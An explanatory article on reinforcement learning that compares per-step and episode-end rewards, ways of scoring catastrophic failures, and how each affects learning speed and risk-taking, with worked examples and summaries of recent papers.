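# Per-step reward and episode-end reward in training agents that can fail catastrophically

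## What are per-step and episode-end rewards, and what makes a failure catastrophic?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a chess game or a simulated road, and receives numbers called rewards that depend on what happens there. Nobody tells it which actions are correct. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that tended to bring more reward become more likely.

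The designer of a task decides what earns reward and when. For example, a robot learning to cross a room can be rewarded for every metre it covers, or once, when it arrives. Rewarding every metre usually helps the robot learn faster. But if the robot can break on the way and still keep the reward for the metres it has covered, a reckless pace can earn more reward than a careful one.

### Agents, episodes and returns

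A state is the situation at one moment (for a robot, its position and speed, say), and an action is what the agent does in that state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an end, after which the environment resets and the agent tries again. The return is the total reward of an episode,

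$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third of a point now. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward, averaged over the luck of the environment and the randomness of the policy.

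Training aims for the policy with the highest expected return. The word "expected" matters when an agent can fail catastrophically, because a policy that earns 20 points half the time and nothing otherwise ranks the same as one that earns 10 every time.

The agent receives per-step reward, usually called dense reward in the literature, during the episode for partial progress, normally at every step. Gymnasium, a widely used library of test tasks, has a typical example in *Walker2D*, where the agent controls a simulated two-legged robot. The agent gets 1 point for each step the robot stays upright, plus an amount proportional to its forward speed, minus a small penalty for violent joint movements. Episode-end reward, usually called sparse reward, comes once, at the end of the episode, and depends on the outcome. In chess with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, for example, the agent gets no feedback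 on its opening until the game is over.

### Frequent reward and informative reward

Per-step reward often gives an agent more feedback than episode-end reward, but the number of rewards is a poor guide to the amount of feedback. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of rewarding a robot arm for moving its fingertip to a target. The guiding reward penalizes the arm at each step for its distance from the target and adds 1 whenever the fingertip is inside. The contact reward is 1 inside the target and 0 everywhere else. The minimum-time reward is −1 at every step until the fingertip comes almost to rest on the target, which ends the episode.

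The minimum-time arm receives a reward of −1 at every step, yet Vasan and colleagues describe this scheme as "an extreme form of sparse reward". The reward is the same whether the arm moves towards the target or away from it, so only the episode's total separates good behaviour from bad. An arm that has never reached the target has no good totals to compare with the bad ones. So although the −1 is given at every step, what the agent can learn from it is much closer to what it could learn from an episode-end reward.

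Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that frequent rewards don't necessarily help an agent learn which actions are good. If a task gives a reward only at the goal, adding the same constant to every reward gives the agent a reward at every step but doesn't help it learn which actions lead to the goal. Penalizing the agent for its distance from the goal also gives it a reward at every step, and does help it learn. To distinguish these cases, they measure how much the choice of action changes the distribution of returns. For a given state, they compare the returns that follow one particular action with the returns that follow from that state in general, then average the difference over the states and actions the agent visits. They call a task "information-sparse" if this average is close to zero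 for every policy the agent might start with, regardless of how often the task gives rewards.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves the best policy unchanged only if the agent cannot change how long the episode lasts. If a maze task gives a reward of 1 for escaping and the designer adds 1 to every step, the agent now gets more reward by wandering inside than by leaving. In a task with fatal failures, a constant bonus rewards the agent for staying alive, because failure ends the bonus. The 1 point per upright step in *Walker2D* is a bonus of this kind.

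The number of transitions that give reward is not a reliable measure of difficulty either. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define reward density as the share of possible transitions between states that give more reward than the base rate, which is usually zero. (A constant reward of −1 has a density of zero, since every transition gives the same reward.) They built a small map with 101 transitions, three of which led to the goal and gave reward. When they removed up to four of the transitions that gave no reward, density rose from 3/101 to as much as 3/97, but an agent moving at random reached the goal less often.

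### Rare in time and rare in space

*Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "sparse" reward. Reward is temporally sparse when it comes only after a sequence of actions, and spatially sparse when few of the available behaviours earn much of it.

Temporal sparsity creates the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which earlier actions caused a later reward or failure. The links can be indirect. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of picking up a key, which is worth something only if the agent later opens the door. Spatial sparsity creates a problem of search, because an agent must find a rewarded behaviour before it can assign credit for it.

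Reward can be spatially sparse without being temporally sparse, or the reverse. A dart thrown at a tiny target is scored at once, but almost every throw scores zero. A long board game against a very weak opponent gives reward only at the end, but most ways of playing win. Vastola and Rajan analyse a task with both kinds of sparsity, in which an agent chases a target, most of its reward depends on where it finishes, and it must finish very close. In their model, spatial sparsity slows learning far more than temporal sparsity does. Episode-end reward is temporally sparse by definition, but whether it is also spatially sparse depends on the task and on how good the agent already is.

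### What makes a failure catastrophic

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use "catastrophe" only for irreparable errors, which ruin the whole attempt at once. For example, a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. They raise this example as an objection to most learning theory, which assumes that an agent can make up for any mistake by doing well enough afterwards.

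In an earlier paper from the same group, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define the payoff of each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent maximises the product of these payoffs, rather than their sum as in ordinary reinforcement learning. A single payoff of zero therefore makes the whole product zero, whereas in a sum it would only add nothing for that round. Small risks also compound, so a 1% risk per round leaves only a 37% chance of getting through a hundred rounds.

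In reward design, a catastrophe is a state that ends the episode, that the agent cannot reverse, and that the designer means to outweigh any earlier progress. The definition has to include the designer's intention because the environment alone does not determine which failures are catastrophic. *Trial without Error* (2017), a study of agents that play Atari games, notes that researchers do not care if such an agent dies millions of times while it learns. The experimenters therefore had to choose which events to count as catastrophes. In Road Runner, they chose dying on the first level. In Pong, they chose letting the paddle go near the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game.

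A fall in a robot simulator is similar. The simulator stands the robot up again for the next episode, so the fall is irreversible only within its own episode. If the fall represents the loss of an expensive machine, the agent can learn that only from the reward.

Other events can resemble a catastrophe in the data a learning algorithm receives. A recoverable error, such as a stumble that wastes two steps, lowers the return but leaves the agent able to earn more. Running out of time is harder to tell apart from a catastrophe because it also stops the episode. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* distinguishes termination, where the episode reaches an end that belongs to the task (success, failure, a robot falling down), from truncation, where something outside the task cuts it short. This matters because many algorithms estimate the value of a step as its reward plus the discounted value of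 the next state. After a termination nothing follows, so the estimate is the reward alone. After a truncation the task could have continued, so the algorithm should still add the discounted value of the last state reached. If the code treats a truncation as a termination, it omits that value, and the agent learns to expect no further reward from a healthy state.

A time limit can also be a real part of the task. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that reaching the limit is then a true ending, and that the agent needs to observe how much time remains because the best action may depend on it.

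An agent can also fail simply by not finishing its task in time. In the minimum-time tasks of Vasan and colleagues, an arm that runs out of time receives a penalty, moves to a new starting position and continues the same episode. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an arm that times out three times and then reaches the target in 25 steps has a return of −385, which is poor even though the arm reached the target.

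Rewards do not always distinguish a catastrophe from a failure to finish the task. In Queue of Cars, a toy problem built by Pardo and colleagues, a vehicle is stuck behind slow traffic, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one place with 50% probability. Overtaking moves it forward with 80% probability but carries a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. The agent earns 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise, so a driver who crashes scores the same as one who is still queuing when time runs out.

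### Three ways to score a catastrophe

Suppose an agent has earned $P$ points when catastrophe strikes, and leave discounting aside.

Under termination only, the episode stops and the agent keeps $P$. What it loses is whatever it would have earned afterwards. *Walker2D* uses this rule by default. The episode ends if the torso drops too low, rises too high or tilts too far, and there is no further charge. A walker that falls after 600 steps keeps the points for all the steps it stood and the distance it covered. (The usual limit of 1,000 steps is a truncation.)

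Under a fixed penalty, a failure ends the episode and the agent finishes with $P - K$, where $K$ is set in advance. Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker*, a similar walking task, gives a little over 300 points for reaching the far end of the terrain and deducts 100 for a fall. A robot that falls after earning 250 points finishes with 150, far more than one that stood still.

An override discards $P$ altogether and puts a set value, often zero, in its place. Driving research has a clear example in *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark that scores a planned four-second stretch of driving. Each component of the score lies between 0 and 1:

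$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

EP is progress along the route, TTC checks that no collision is imminent, and C is comfort. NC falls to 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and DAC falls to 0 if it leaves the drivable area. If either is 0, the whole score is 0, however far the car got. A car that makes no progress but stays safe and comfortable still gets 7/12, so under this score such a crash ranks below making no progress. Hitting a static object sets NC to 0.5, which halves the score.

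*Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that the added components allow a compromise, such as a little less comfort for a little more progress, but nothing can make up for failure on a multiplied component. *PlanWAM* (October 2026), a driving system, still reports the score and calls the multiplied terms safety gates. A newer version of the benchmark adds traffic lights and driving direction to the multiplied terms.

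The choice of scoring rule is separate from the choice of when to give reward, although the two tend to be linked in practice. A per-step scheme has already given the agent a total reward of $P$ by the time of the catastrophe, so the easy default is to let the agent keep it. With episode-end reward, the grader can simply score the whole episode as zero. But per-step reward can also override the total to zero if the last reward is $-P$, which cancels everything before it. An override to zero is therefore a penalty that grows with the agent's progress, while a fixed penalty stays the same size.

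### A robot with ten steps

A small example lets us compare these rules by hand. A robot has ten steps to cover as much ground as it can. At each step it chooses between a careful move, which covers 1 metre without risk, and a fast move, which covers 2 metres but has a 10% chance of a fall. If the robot falls, it is destroyed, the episode ends and it earns nothing for that move. Each metre is worth 1 point. There is no discounting, and the robot knows how many steps remain and how far it has come. The example resembles Queue of Cars, except that all ground covered is worth points.

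Per-step reward credits the robot with each metre as it covers it, while episode-end reward credits it with the whole distance when the episode stops. If both treat a fall the same way, an episode's return is the same under both, and the timing affects only how easily the robot learns.

How to score a fall is a separate choice. Say the robot makes four fast moves safely, covering 8 metres, and falls on the fifth. If the fall only ends the episode, the return is 8. A fixed penalty of 5 reduces it to 3, and an override sets it to 0. A robot that moves carefully throughout gets 10 under all three rules, since they differ only for episodes that contain a fall.

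## Why can reward at every step speed up learning?

Per-step and episode-end reward can differ greatly in how many episodes the agent needs before it behaves well, even when they give every episode the same return, as they can for the ten-step robot. With per-step reward, an agent can earn something long before it can finish the task. Each action also gets its own score soon after it is taken.

### Success by chance

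Suppose a task takes twenty steps, with two actions to choose from at each, and one wrong choice anywhere spoils the attempt. An untrained agent chooses at random and is right half the time. Its chance of getting all twenty right is

$$0.5^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

If the agent is rewarded only for finishing, it needs about a million episodes, on average, to get its first reward. Every episode before that returns zero, which gives the learning algorithm no basis for ranking one action above another. Each additional step in the task doubles the average number of episodes needed.

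Now suppose the agent gets a point for each correct step and the episode stops at the first mistake. The agent earns a point in half of its first episodes, so it can learn the first step quickly. After that, it earns a second point in half of its episodes, and the same pattern repeats for later steps. If it takes ten episodes to learn each step, it learns all twenty steps in two hundred episodes.

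The gap is this wide only because the agent performs so poorly at first. An agent that is right 90% of the time at each step completes all twenty steps in about 12% of its episodes, and one that is right 99% of the time completes them in about 82%. At those rates, the agent receives episode-end reward often enough to learn from it.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans et al., 2026) describes the same problem for language models that learn to solve long problems. In an illustrative simulated task, more than 12 million attempts fail before one succeeds. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, training on the final answer alone could use about 0.2% of a model's attempts. Also giving credit for intermediate results raised the share to about 95%.

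Per-step reward can help an agent search even if it does not measure progress. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) describes a 1993 result by Koenig and Simmons about Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of the return for every action in every state. If all the estimates start at zero and only the goal gives reward, they stay at zero until the agent reaches the goal by chance, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states. If every step gives a reward of −1 instead, actions the agent has tried have lower estimates than those it has not, so it keeps trying new ones. The time then grows only with the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

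### One score for many actions

An agent that earns reward still has to work out which actions contributed to it. REINFORCE, one of the simplest learning algorithms, makes each action in an episode more likely in proportion to the return. If the only reward comes at the end, the return is the same for every action, so REINFORCE reinforces them all equally. A mistake in an episode that happens to end well becomes more likely along with the good actions, and the agent has to average over many episodes to tell them apart.

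Suppose that in a variant of the twenty-step task, each correct step earns a point regardless of the others, and the agent sees only its total at the end. Reward is no longer rare, since a random agent scores about 10. But a correct choice at the seventh step adds only 1 to the total, while random choices at the other nineteen steps give it a standard deviation of about 2.2. The agent needs about 76 episodes before the estimated effect of the seventh step is twice its standard error. If it received each point immediately, it could compare the two actions at that step after trying each once.

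The number of episodes needed to judge one action grows much more slowly with the number of steps than the number needed to reach a first success. With two hundred steps, the agent needs about 800 episodes to judge one action, roughly ten times as many as with twenty steps.

### The delay between cause and effect

An agent that estimates the value of each action only from its reward and the value of the next state learns about a distant reward slowly. The first time it reaches the goal, only the estimate for the last move changes. The next time, the estimate for the move before that can change too, and so on back to the start. Reward close to each action makes much of this relay unnecessary. (Other algorithms carry a reward back over many steps at once, usually at the price of noisier estimates.)

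Discounting also makes right and wrong moves hard to tell apart when the reward is distant. Sowerby and colleagues study a chain of 60 states with the agent at one end, the goal at the other and a discount factor of 0.95. At the start, a reward of 1 at the goal is worth about 0.05. The right and wrong moves there differ in value by only 0.0024, so a small estimation error can make the wrong move look better. With a penalty of 1 per step instead of the goal reward, the smallest difference is about 0.0485, twenty times larger.

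Sowerby and colleagues measure how far ahead an agent has to look by finding the lowest discount factor at which the intended behaviour is still the best. They call this the "subjective discount" of a reward function. A low value means that even a short-sighted agent would behave as intended.

They tested this measure on a small grid with a goal, a lava square to avoid and moves that sometimes slip sideways. Out of roughly 10 million random reward functions, 5,000 made the intended route the best one. Q-learning learned that route at very different speeds under these 5,000, and generally faster when the subjective discount was low, though the link was loose. When they designed rewards for a range of subjective discounts, the agent learned fastest at an intermediate value, so a shorter lookahead is not always better. These results also come from only one simple algorithm in tiny environments.

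### Is late payment itself the obstacle?

Agents may learn long tasks slowly because the reward comes at the end. Vastola and Rajan tested this idea in their target-chasing task, which separates temporal from spatial sparsity and is simple enough to solve with equations.

In each episode, the agent commits to a series of velocities and finishes wherever they add up to. Its return has two parts: a cost for effort, and a bonus that is large only if it finishes close to the target. In the simplest version the target stays in one place. Let $E$ be the squared distance between the target and the agent's average finishing point, measured in units of the target's effective size. (The effective size combines the width of the target with the scatter of the agent's own exploration.) If effort costs little, training reduces $E$ at a rate

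$$\frac{dE}{d\tau} \propto -E\,e^{-E/2}$$

where $\tau$ is training time. Close to the target, the exponential factor is near 1 and the agent improves quickly. Far away, almost none of its attempts earn the bonus, and the factor brings learning nearly to a halt. An agent that starts six target-sizes away needs almost 9,000 times as long as one that starts four away.

The formula for the learning time does not include the number of time steps, and the learning time barely changed when Vastola and Rajan simulated the task with different numbers of steps. However, the learning time grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions.

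Giving the bonus only at the end of the episode has a smaller drawback. The bonus depends only on the sum of the agent's moves, so the agent first learns to reach the target by a crooked path and then straightens the path to save effort. The time this straightening takes depends on how heavily the return penalizes effort, but the remaining error shrinks exponentially, whatever the number of steps.

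The agent can also avoid the slowdown without earlier reward if it scatters its attempts widely while it is far from the target and narrows them as it gets closer. Its learning time then grows with the cube of the starting distance, so starting six target-sizes away instead of four takes a little over three times as long, rather than thousands of times. A similar spread arises naturally when the target's position varies a lot between episodes, because the agent makes errors in tracking it.

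This result differs from that of the twenty-step task, where each added step doubles the wait because it halves the share of action sequences that earn any reward. In the chasing task, that share stays the same because Vastola and Rajan scale the agent's initial moves so that its finishing points are equally spread out however many steps it takes. Delaying the reward therefore doesn't make a task exponentially hard unless the added steps also make success rarer.

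The model is simplified in several ways. The agent chooses all its moves in advance and cannot correct them. Its policy is linear, with separate parameters for every time step, whereas a neural network normally uses the same parameters throughout. The equations describe the average course of learning over a very large number of episodes, which removes all noise from the updates. Noise is the main drawback of giving many actions a single score, so the model cannot show how large that drawback is. Vastola and Rajan do not claim that their results hold in all environments.

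### What an agent can learn from totals alone

Two theoretical papers from 2025 compare how many episodes a learner needs when it sees only the total reward of each episode and when it sees the reward of every step. They appear to reach opposite conclusions.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Their method first reconstructs the missing step rewards. It looks for a reward function whose values, added up along each recorded episode, come as close as possible to the recorded total. It then fills in the step rewards and hands the data to any algorithm that needs them. With $N$ recorded episodes of $H$ steps, the resulting error in the estimated return of a policy is at most about

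$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{N}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $C$ measures how well the data cover the policy. To find $C$, take each action in each state, divide how often the policy takes it by how often it occurs in the data, and keep the largest ratio.

Surprisingly, $C$ concerns single actions rather than whole episodes. Suppose an agent makes twenty choices between two actions, the recorded choices were random, and the state at each step does not depend on earlier choices. A policy that always picks the first action takes it twice as often as it appears in the data, so $C = 2$. But the policy's full sequence of twenty actions appears in only about one in a million recorded episodes. Before this result, the natural way to bound the error would have used a ratio of about a million instead of 2.

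If a reconstruction overestimates one step and underestimates another, the errors may cancel in one episode's total, but they show up in the totals of other episodes. Many recorded episodes pass through the same state, having reached it in different ways and going on to different endings, so errors that cancel in one combination of beginning and ending do not cancel in the others.

The theorem requires that the reward of a step depend only on the current state and action, that the true reward function be among the candidates, and that $C$ be small. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from totals is statistically no harder, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. Those factors can be large in practice. The bound on the number of episodes grows with $H^3$, which is 8,000 for twenty steps, although the number actually needed may be lower. They also point out that if a language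 model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, its state is the entire text so far. Covering every state then means covering every text, and the advantage disappears.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must collect their own data. It gives an algorithm that learns from each episode's total reward and needs about $H$ times as many episodes as a comparable algorithm that receives a reward at every step. This holds if some single mixture of states and actions would cover everything the candidate policies might do, and if the learner's candidate functions are rich enough.

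They also construct a two-step problem in which learning from totals takes exponentially more episodes than learning from both rewards. The agent picks from a large set of directions in $d$-dimensional space without knowing which one is best. The first reward rises as the pick gets closer to the best direction, and the second falls by the same amount. An exact hit adds a small bonus to the first reward. An agent that sees both rewards can use them to judge how close its picks are, and needs a number of episodes that grows with about $d^2$. In the total, the rise and fall cancel, so every wrong direction has an average total of 2/3, however close it is, and the best direction has 7/9. An agent that sees only the total has to try directions one by one, and in 100 dimensions there can be more than 600 million of them.

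The two papers do not conflict, because the hard problem violates the coverage condition. If a data set has to include 600 million directions, at least one of them makes up no more than a 600-millionth of the data, so $C$ is at least 600 million for a policy that picks that direction. Jia and colleagues' bound then also allows for an enormous number of episodes. An agent with step rewards does well without coverage because the rewards follow a simple pattern, which lets it work out the best direction from others it has tried. Adding up the rewards destroys that pattern. The total reward is therefore nearly as useful as step rewards if the data already contain good behaviour, but step rewards can be far better for finding good behaviour.

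### Partial credit at the end or along the way

Per-step reward usually gives agents credit for incomplete work and gives it earlier. Fu and colleagues compare three schemes that separate these two changes. The first rewards only a fully correct result. The second also gives reward only at the end, but the reward is the share of the parts that the agent completed. The third rewards each part as the agent completes it.

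They calculate the signal-to-noise ratio of a training update under each reward scheme, which is the size of the average update divided by its standard deviation. The task has $n$ parts, and the agent completes each part with probability $p$ once it has completed the parts it depends on. The table shows how the ratio changes with $n$ in two cases, leaving out constant factors.

| Reward | Parts are independent | Each part needs the one before |
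|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, at the end | $p^{n/2}$ | $p^{n/2}$ |
| Share completed, at the end | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Each part when completed | $\sqrt{n}$ | constant |

The ratio grows only with the square root of the number of episodes averaged. With an all-or-nothing reward, $p = 0.5$ and $n = 20$, the ratio is roughly one in a thousand, so the agent needs about a million episodes for a usable update, which is also about how many it needs to succeed once by chance.

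Moving from the first row to the second removes the exponential factor, even though the reward still comes at the end. This fits Vastola and Rajan's conclusion that rare success harms learning most. Giving reward earlier brings a further gain, which Fu and colleagues prove is at least on the order of $\sqrt{n}/\log n$. This gain comes from less noisy updates, an effect the chasing model leaves out.

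The theorem treats $p$ as fixed, so it describes a single update, not a whole course of training. Per-part reward also works less well if many parts depend on one rare success, because they then succeed or fail together. The framework assumes that an agent cannot lose progress, which suits a mathematical proof, where a finished lemma stays finished, but excludes catastrophes.

Fu and colleagues turn the third scheme into a training method called progressive point matching. For each problem, a language model breaks a reference solution into a list of intermediate results. A second model goes through the attempt of the model being trained in segments and counts how many of these results it has reached. The reward for each segment is the increase in that count. Reaching a later result also gives credit for the earlier ones that led to it, so a shorter solution isn't penalized for skipping them.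 Reaching the final answer gives credit for every result on the list. If some policy reaches the answer every time, the policies with the highest total reward are exactly those that always reach it. The proof does not cover tasks in which every policy sometimes fails.

The experiments trained small Qwen3 language models on two tasks. In one, the model solved a series of independent arithmetic puzzles. In the other, it applied a series of operations to a matrix, each to the result of the last. In both tasks, the model learned faster with a reward for each part than with an all-or-nothing reward. This advantage grew with the number of parts, and it grew more quickly for the independent puzzles, as the theorem predicts.

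A third task used synthetic word problems that take 8, 16 or 24 operations to solve. The success rates after equal amounts of training were:

| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Intermediate results, scored at the end | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Intermediate results, scored by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |
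| Logical consistency of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |

On the shortest problems, rewarding only the final answer worked slightly better than scoring by segment. At 16 operations, partial credit raised the success rate from 8.4% to 33.4% without changing when the reward came, and scoring by segment added another 8 percentage points. At 24 operations, only scoring by segment made much difference. All the schemes with intermediate scores also rewarded the final answer. When Fu and colleagues removed that reward from progressive point matching, success at 24 operations fell to 6.3%.

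Results on real mathematics problems also depend on how often the model succeeds before training. On problems that a Qwen3 model almost never solved, training on final answers left its success rate at 0.4%, while progressive point matching raised it to 3.5%. On an easier collection, where the untrained model already solved 41.6% of the test problems, training on final answers reached 44.1% and progressive point matching reached 45.9%. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, training on final answers did better, with 56.0% against 53.5%. Experiments with robots have also produced better final policies with episode-end reward.

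### Step rewards that teach badly

In the last row of the word-problem table, the reward for each segment depended on whether a judge model found it logically consistent. At every length, this reward did worse than rewarding only the final answer. A trainee can earn it by writing consistent sentences that get no closer to the answer.

In 2022, Sowerby and colleagues found large differences in how well per-step rewards helped an agent learn on a chain of 60 states. Walking straight to the goal was the best behavior under every reward they compared, so the rewards differed only in their effect on learning. The baseline gave −1 for each step and +1 at the goal. One alternative made every third state a subgoal and reduced the penalty there to −0.7. The agent learned more slowly with these subgoals than without them.

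Simple arithmetic suggests why. An agent that walks towards the goal reaches a subgoal on every third step and averages a reward of −0.9 per step. An agent that shuttles between a subgoal and the state next to it averages −0.85. Walking to the goal is still better in the long run because it ends the penalties, but an agent has to look far ahead to find that out. The subjective discount of this reward was about 0.95, no lower than the task's own discount factor. The baseline's was 0.92.

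Subgoal rewards that increased towards the goal lowered the subjective discount to 0.82, and the agent learned much faster than it did with equal subgoal rewards. Sowerby and colleagues then used an optimization program to choose a separate reward for each of the 60 states. These rewards had a subjective discount of 0.21, so an agent that looked barely more than one step ahead would still move the right way. The program kept all the rewards before the goal negative so that no state along the way was more attractive than finishing. For comparison, they tested another reward function that gave every state its own value but made the right and wrong moves worth almost the same. The agent learned far more slowly with this function, although it received just as many rewards.

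## What does the agent maximise when a catastrophe can end the episode?

The agent still maximises its expected return. A catastrophe lowers that return by the reward the agent could still have earned, plus anything the scoring rule deducts. The ten-step robot example is small enough to solve exactly. The robot's careful move covers 1 metre safely, and its fast move covers 2 metres with a 10% chance of a fall.

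### When care pays

Let $V$ be the return the robot can expect from the steps after this one, provided it stays upright, and let $K$ be the penalty for a fall. A careful move is worth $1 + V$. A fast move is worth

$$0.9\,(2 + V) - 0.1K$$

The careful move is better when $1 + V > 1.8 + 0.9V - 0.1K$, which simplifies to

$$V + K > 8$$

A fast move gains 0.8 metres on average but has a one-in-ten chance of losing $V + K$ points. So the robot should be careful exactly when $V + K$ is more than 8.

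### Termination only

With no penalty, $K$ is zero and the agent loses only future reward in a catastrophe. We can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step, where $V = 0$ and the fast move is worth 1.8, compared with 1 for the alternative. That 1.8 becomes $V$ for the step before, and so on.

| Steps left | $V$ after this step | Better move | Expected return from here |
|---|---|---|---|
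| 1 | 0 | fast | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.80 | fast | 3.42 |
| 3 | 3.42 | fast | 4.88 |
| 4 | 4.88 | fast | 6.19 |
| 5 | 6.19 | fast | 7.37 |
| 6 | 7.37 | fast | 8.43 |
| 7 | 8.43 | careful | 9.43 |
| 10 | 11.43 | careful | 12.43 |

The best policy is to move carefully for four steps and then fast for six. It earns 12.43 points on average, compared with 10 for moving carefully throughout, and the agent falls in 47% of episodes ($1 - 0.9^6$). Moving fast throughout would earn 11.72 points on average, and the agent would fall in 65% of episodes.

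A robot that made its six fast moves before its four careful ones would fall just as often, but its expected total would be only 10.56 points, because a robot that falls early also loses the reward from the later steps. When termination is the only penalty for a fall, the agent therefore leaves its risky moves until the end, when a fall would lose it the least reward.

Trained agents do this too. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, and showed them how much time remained. The agents learned to hop efficiently, then throw themselves forward and fall just before time ran out, which added a little distance. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) had to prevent something similar in a four-legged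 robot that earns its main reward for being near a target when the episode ends. If the reward period was too short, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. The simulated episode ended before this mattered, but a real robot would have crashed. Giving the reward over the last second of a six-second episode made it worthwhile for the robot to arrive and stand still.

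Early in a long episode, termination can strongly deter failure even without an added penalty. *DeepMimic* (2018), a method for training simulated characters to copy recorded movements, ends the episode when the character's torso or head touches the ground. The character receives zero reward for the remaining time, so it loses almost the whole return if it falls near the start. Early termination also keeps the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the floor.

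When a failure ends the episode, the agent loses only the reward it would have earned afterwards, unless the designer adds a penalty. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on training cars to drive without resets, shows that when collisions end the episode, standard Q-learning estimates the value of driving up to the first crash.

### A fixed penalty

A penalty of 5 for falling lowers the future reward that makes care worthwhile from 8 points to 3. The robot is then careful for seven steps and fast for three, and it falls in 27% of episodes. Its expected total is 10.52 points after penalties.

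With any penalty below 8, the robot still gambles on the last step, where it has no future reward to lose. With a penalty above 8, it is always careful. The threshold is specific to this example because it depends on how much a gamble gains and how often it fails.

### An override to zero

An override to zero takes away the $P$ points earned so far, so it works like a fixed penalty with $K = P$. A robot that will be careful on all later steps should be careful on this step too if $V + P > 8$.

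If the robot makes $k$ fast moves out of ten, it survives with probability $0.9^k$ and then has $10 + k$ points. Its expected return is

$$0.9^k\,(10 + k)$$

which is 10 for no fast moves, 9.9 for one, 9.72 for two, and less for each further one. Constant care wins, but narrowly. The timing of the fast moves makes no difference here, because a fall leaves the robot with zero whenever it happens. As the robot advances, it has more earned reward to lose and less future reward, and on the careful path the two always add up to 9.

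That total depends on the length of the task. With eight steps instead of ten, moving carefully throughout earns 8 points and making one fast move earns $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ on average, so the robot makes the fast move.

An override also deters very little when the agent has earned very little. Suppose a jammed motor has held the robot at the start for five steps, so it has earned nothing and has five steps left. Moving carefully throughout would earn 5 points. Four fast moves and one careful move would earn an expected 5.90, with a 34% chance of a fall. A fifth fast move would add risk without changing the expected return. An override to −5 instead of zero would make a fall 5 points worse, and moving carefully throughout would again be best.

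Like the jammed robot, the Queue of Cars driver has no earlier reward to lose in a crash. When it is one place from the exit with one step left, it should overtake, because overtaking succeeds more often than waiting and a collision is no worse than running out of time. With plenty of time left, waiting would almost certainly get it to the exit.

### Two payment schedules, one objective

With per-step reward, the robot has already received points when it falls, so an override has to take them back. A robot that covers 8 metres in four fast moves and falls on the fifth receives 2, 2, 2, 2 and −8, a total of zero. With episode-end reward, the robot receives its whole distance as a single reward at the end if it is still upright, and nothing before then. The robot that falls on the fifth move therefore receives 0 at every step. A robot that covers 12 metres and survives receives a total of 12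 under either scheme.

Each episode has the same return under both schemes, so each policy has the same expected return under both, and the optimal policies are identical. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, call two tasks "strictly return-equivalent" if they differ only in how they spread the same total reward over an episode, and prove that such tasks have the same optimal policies when rewards are not discounted.

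So when an agent rewarded at each step takes more risks than one rewarded at the end, per-step reward itself may not be the cause. The two schemes may treat a catastrophe differently, discounting may have made their returns differ, or one of the agents may not have learned its best policy yet. The robot that falls in 47% of episodes does so because it keeps its points after a fall. It would behave the same way if it received those points in a lump sum after the fall.

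The two schedules can still differ greatly in how easily an agent learns from them. Rudin and colleagues found training less stable when the task reward came only at the end of the episode, and only if the robot had not crashed. Their algorithm uses a critic, a network that predicts the return from each state, and this outcome was hard for it to predict. Sometimes changing the random seed was enough to make a training run fail. They doubled the amount of experience used for each update and cut episodes from 20 seconds to 6, among other changes.

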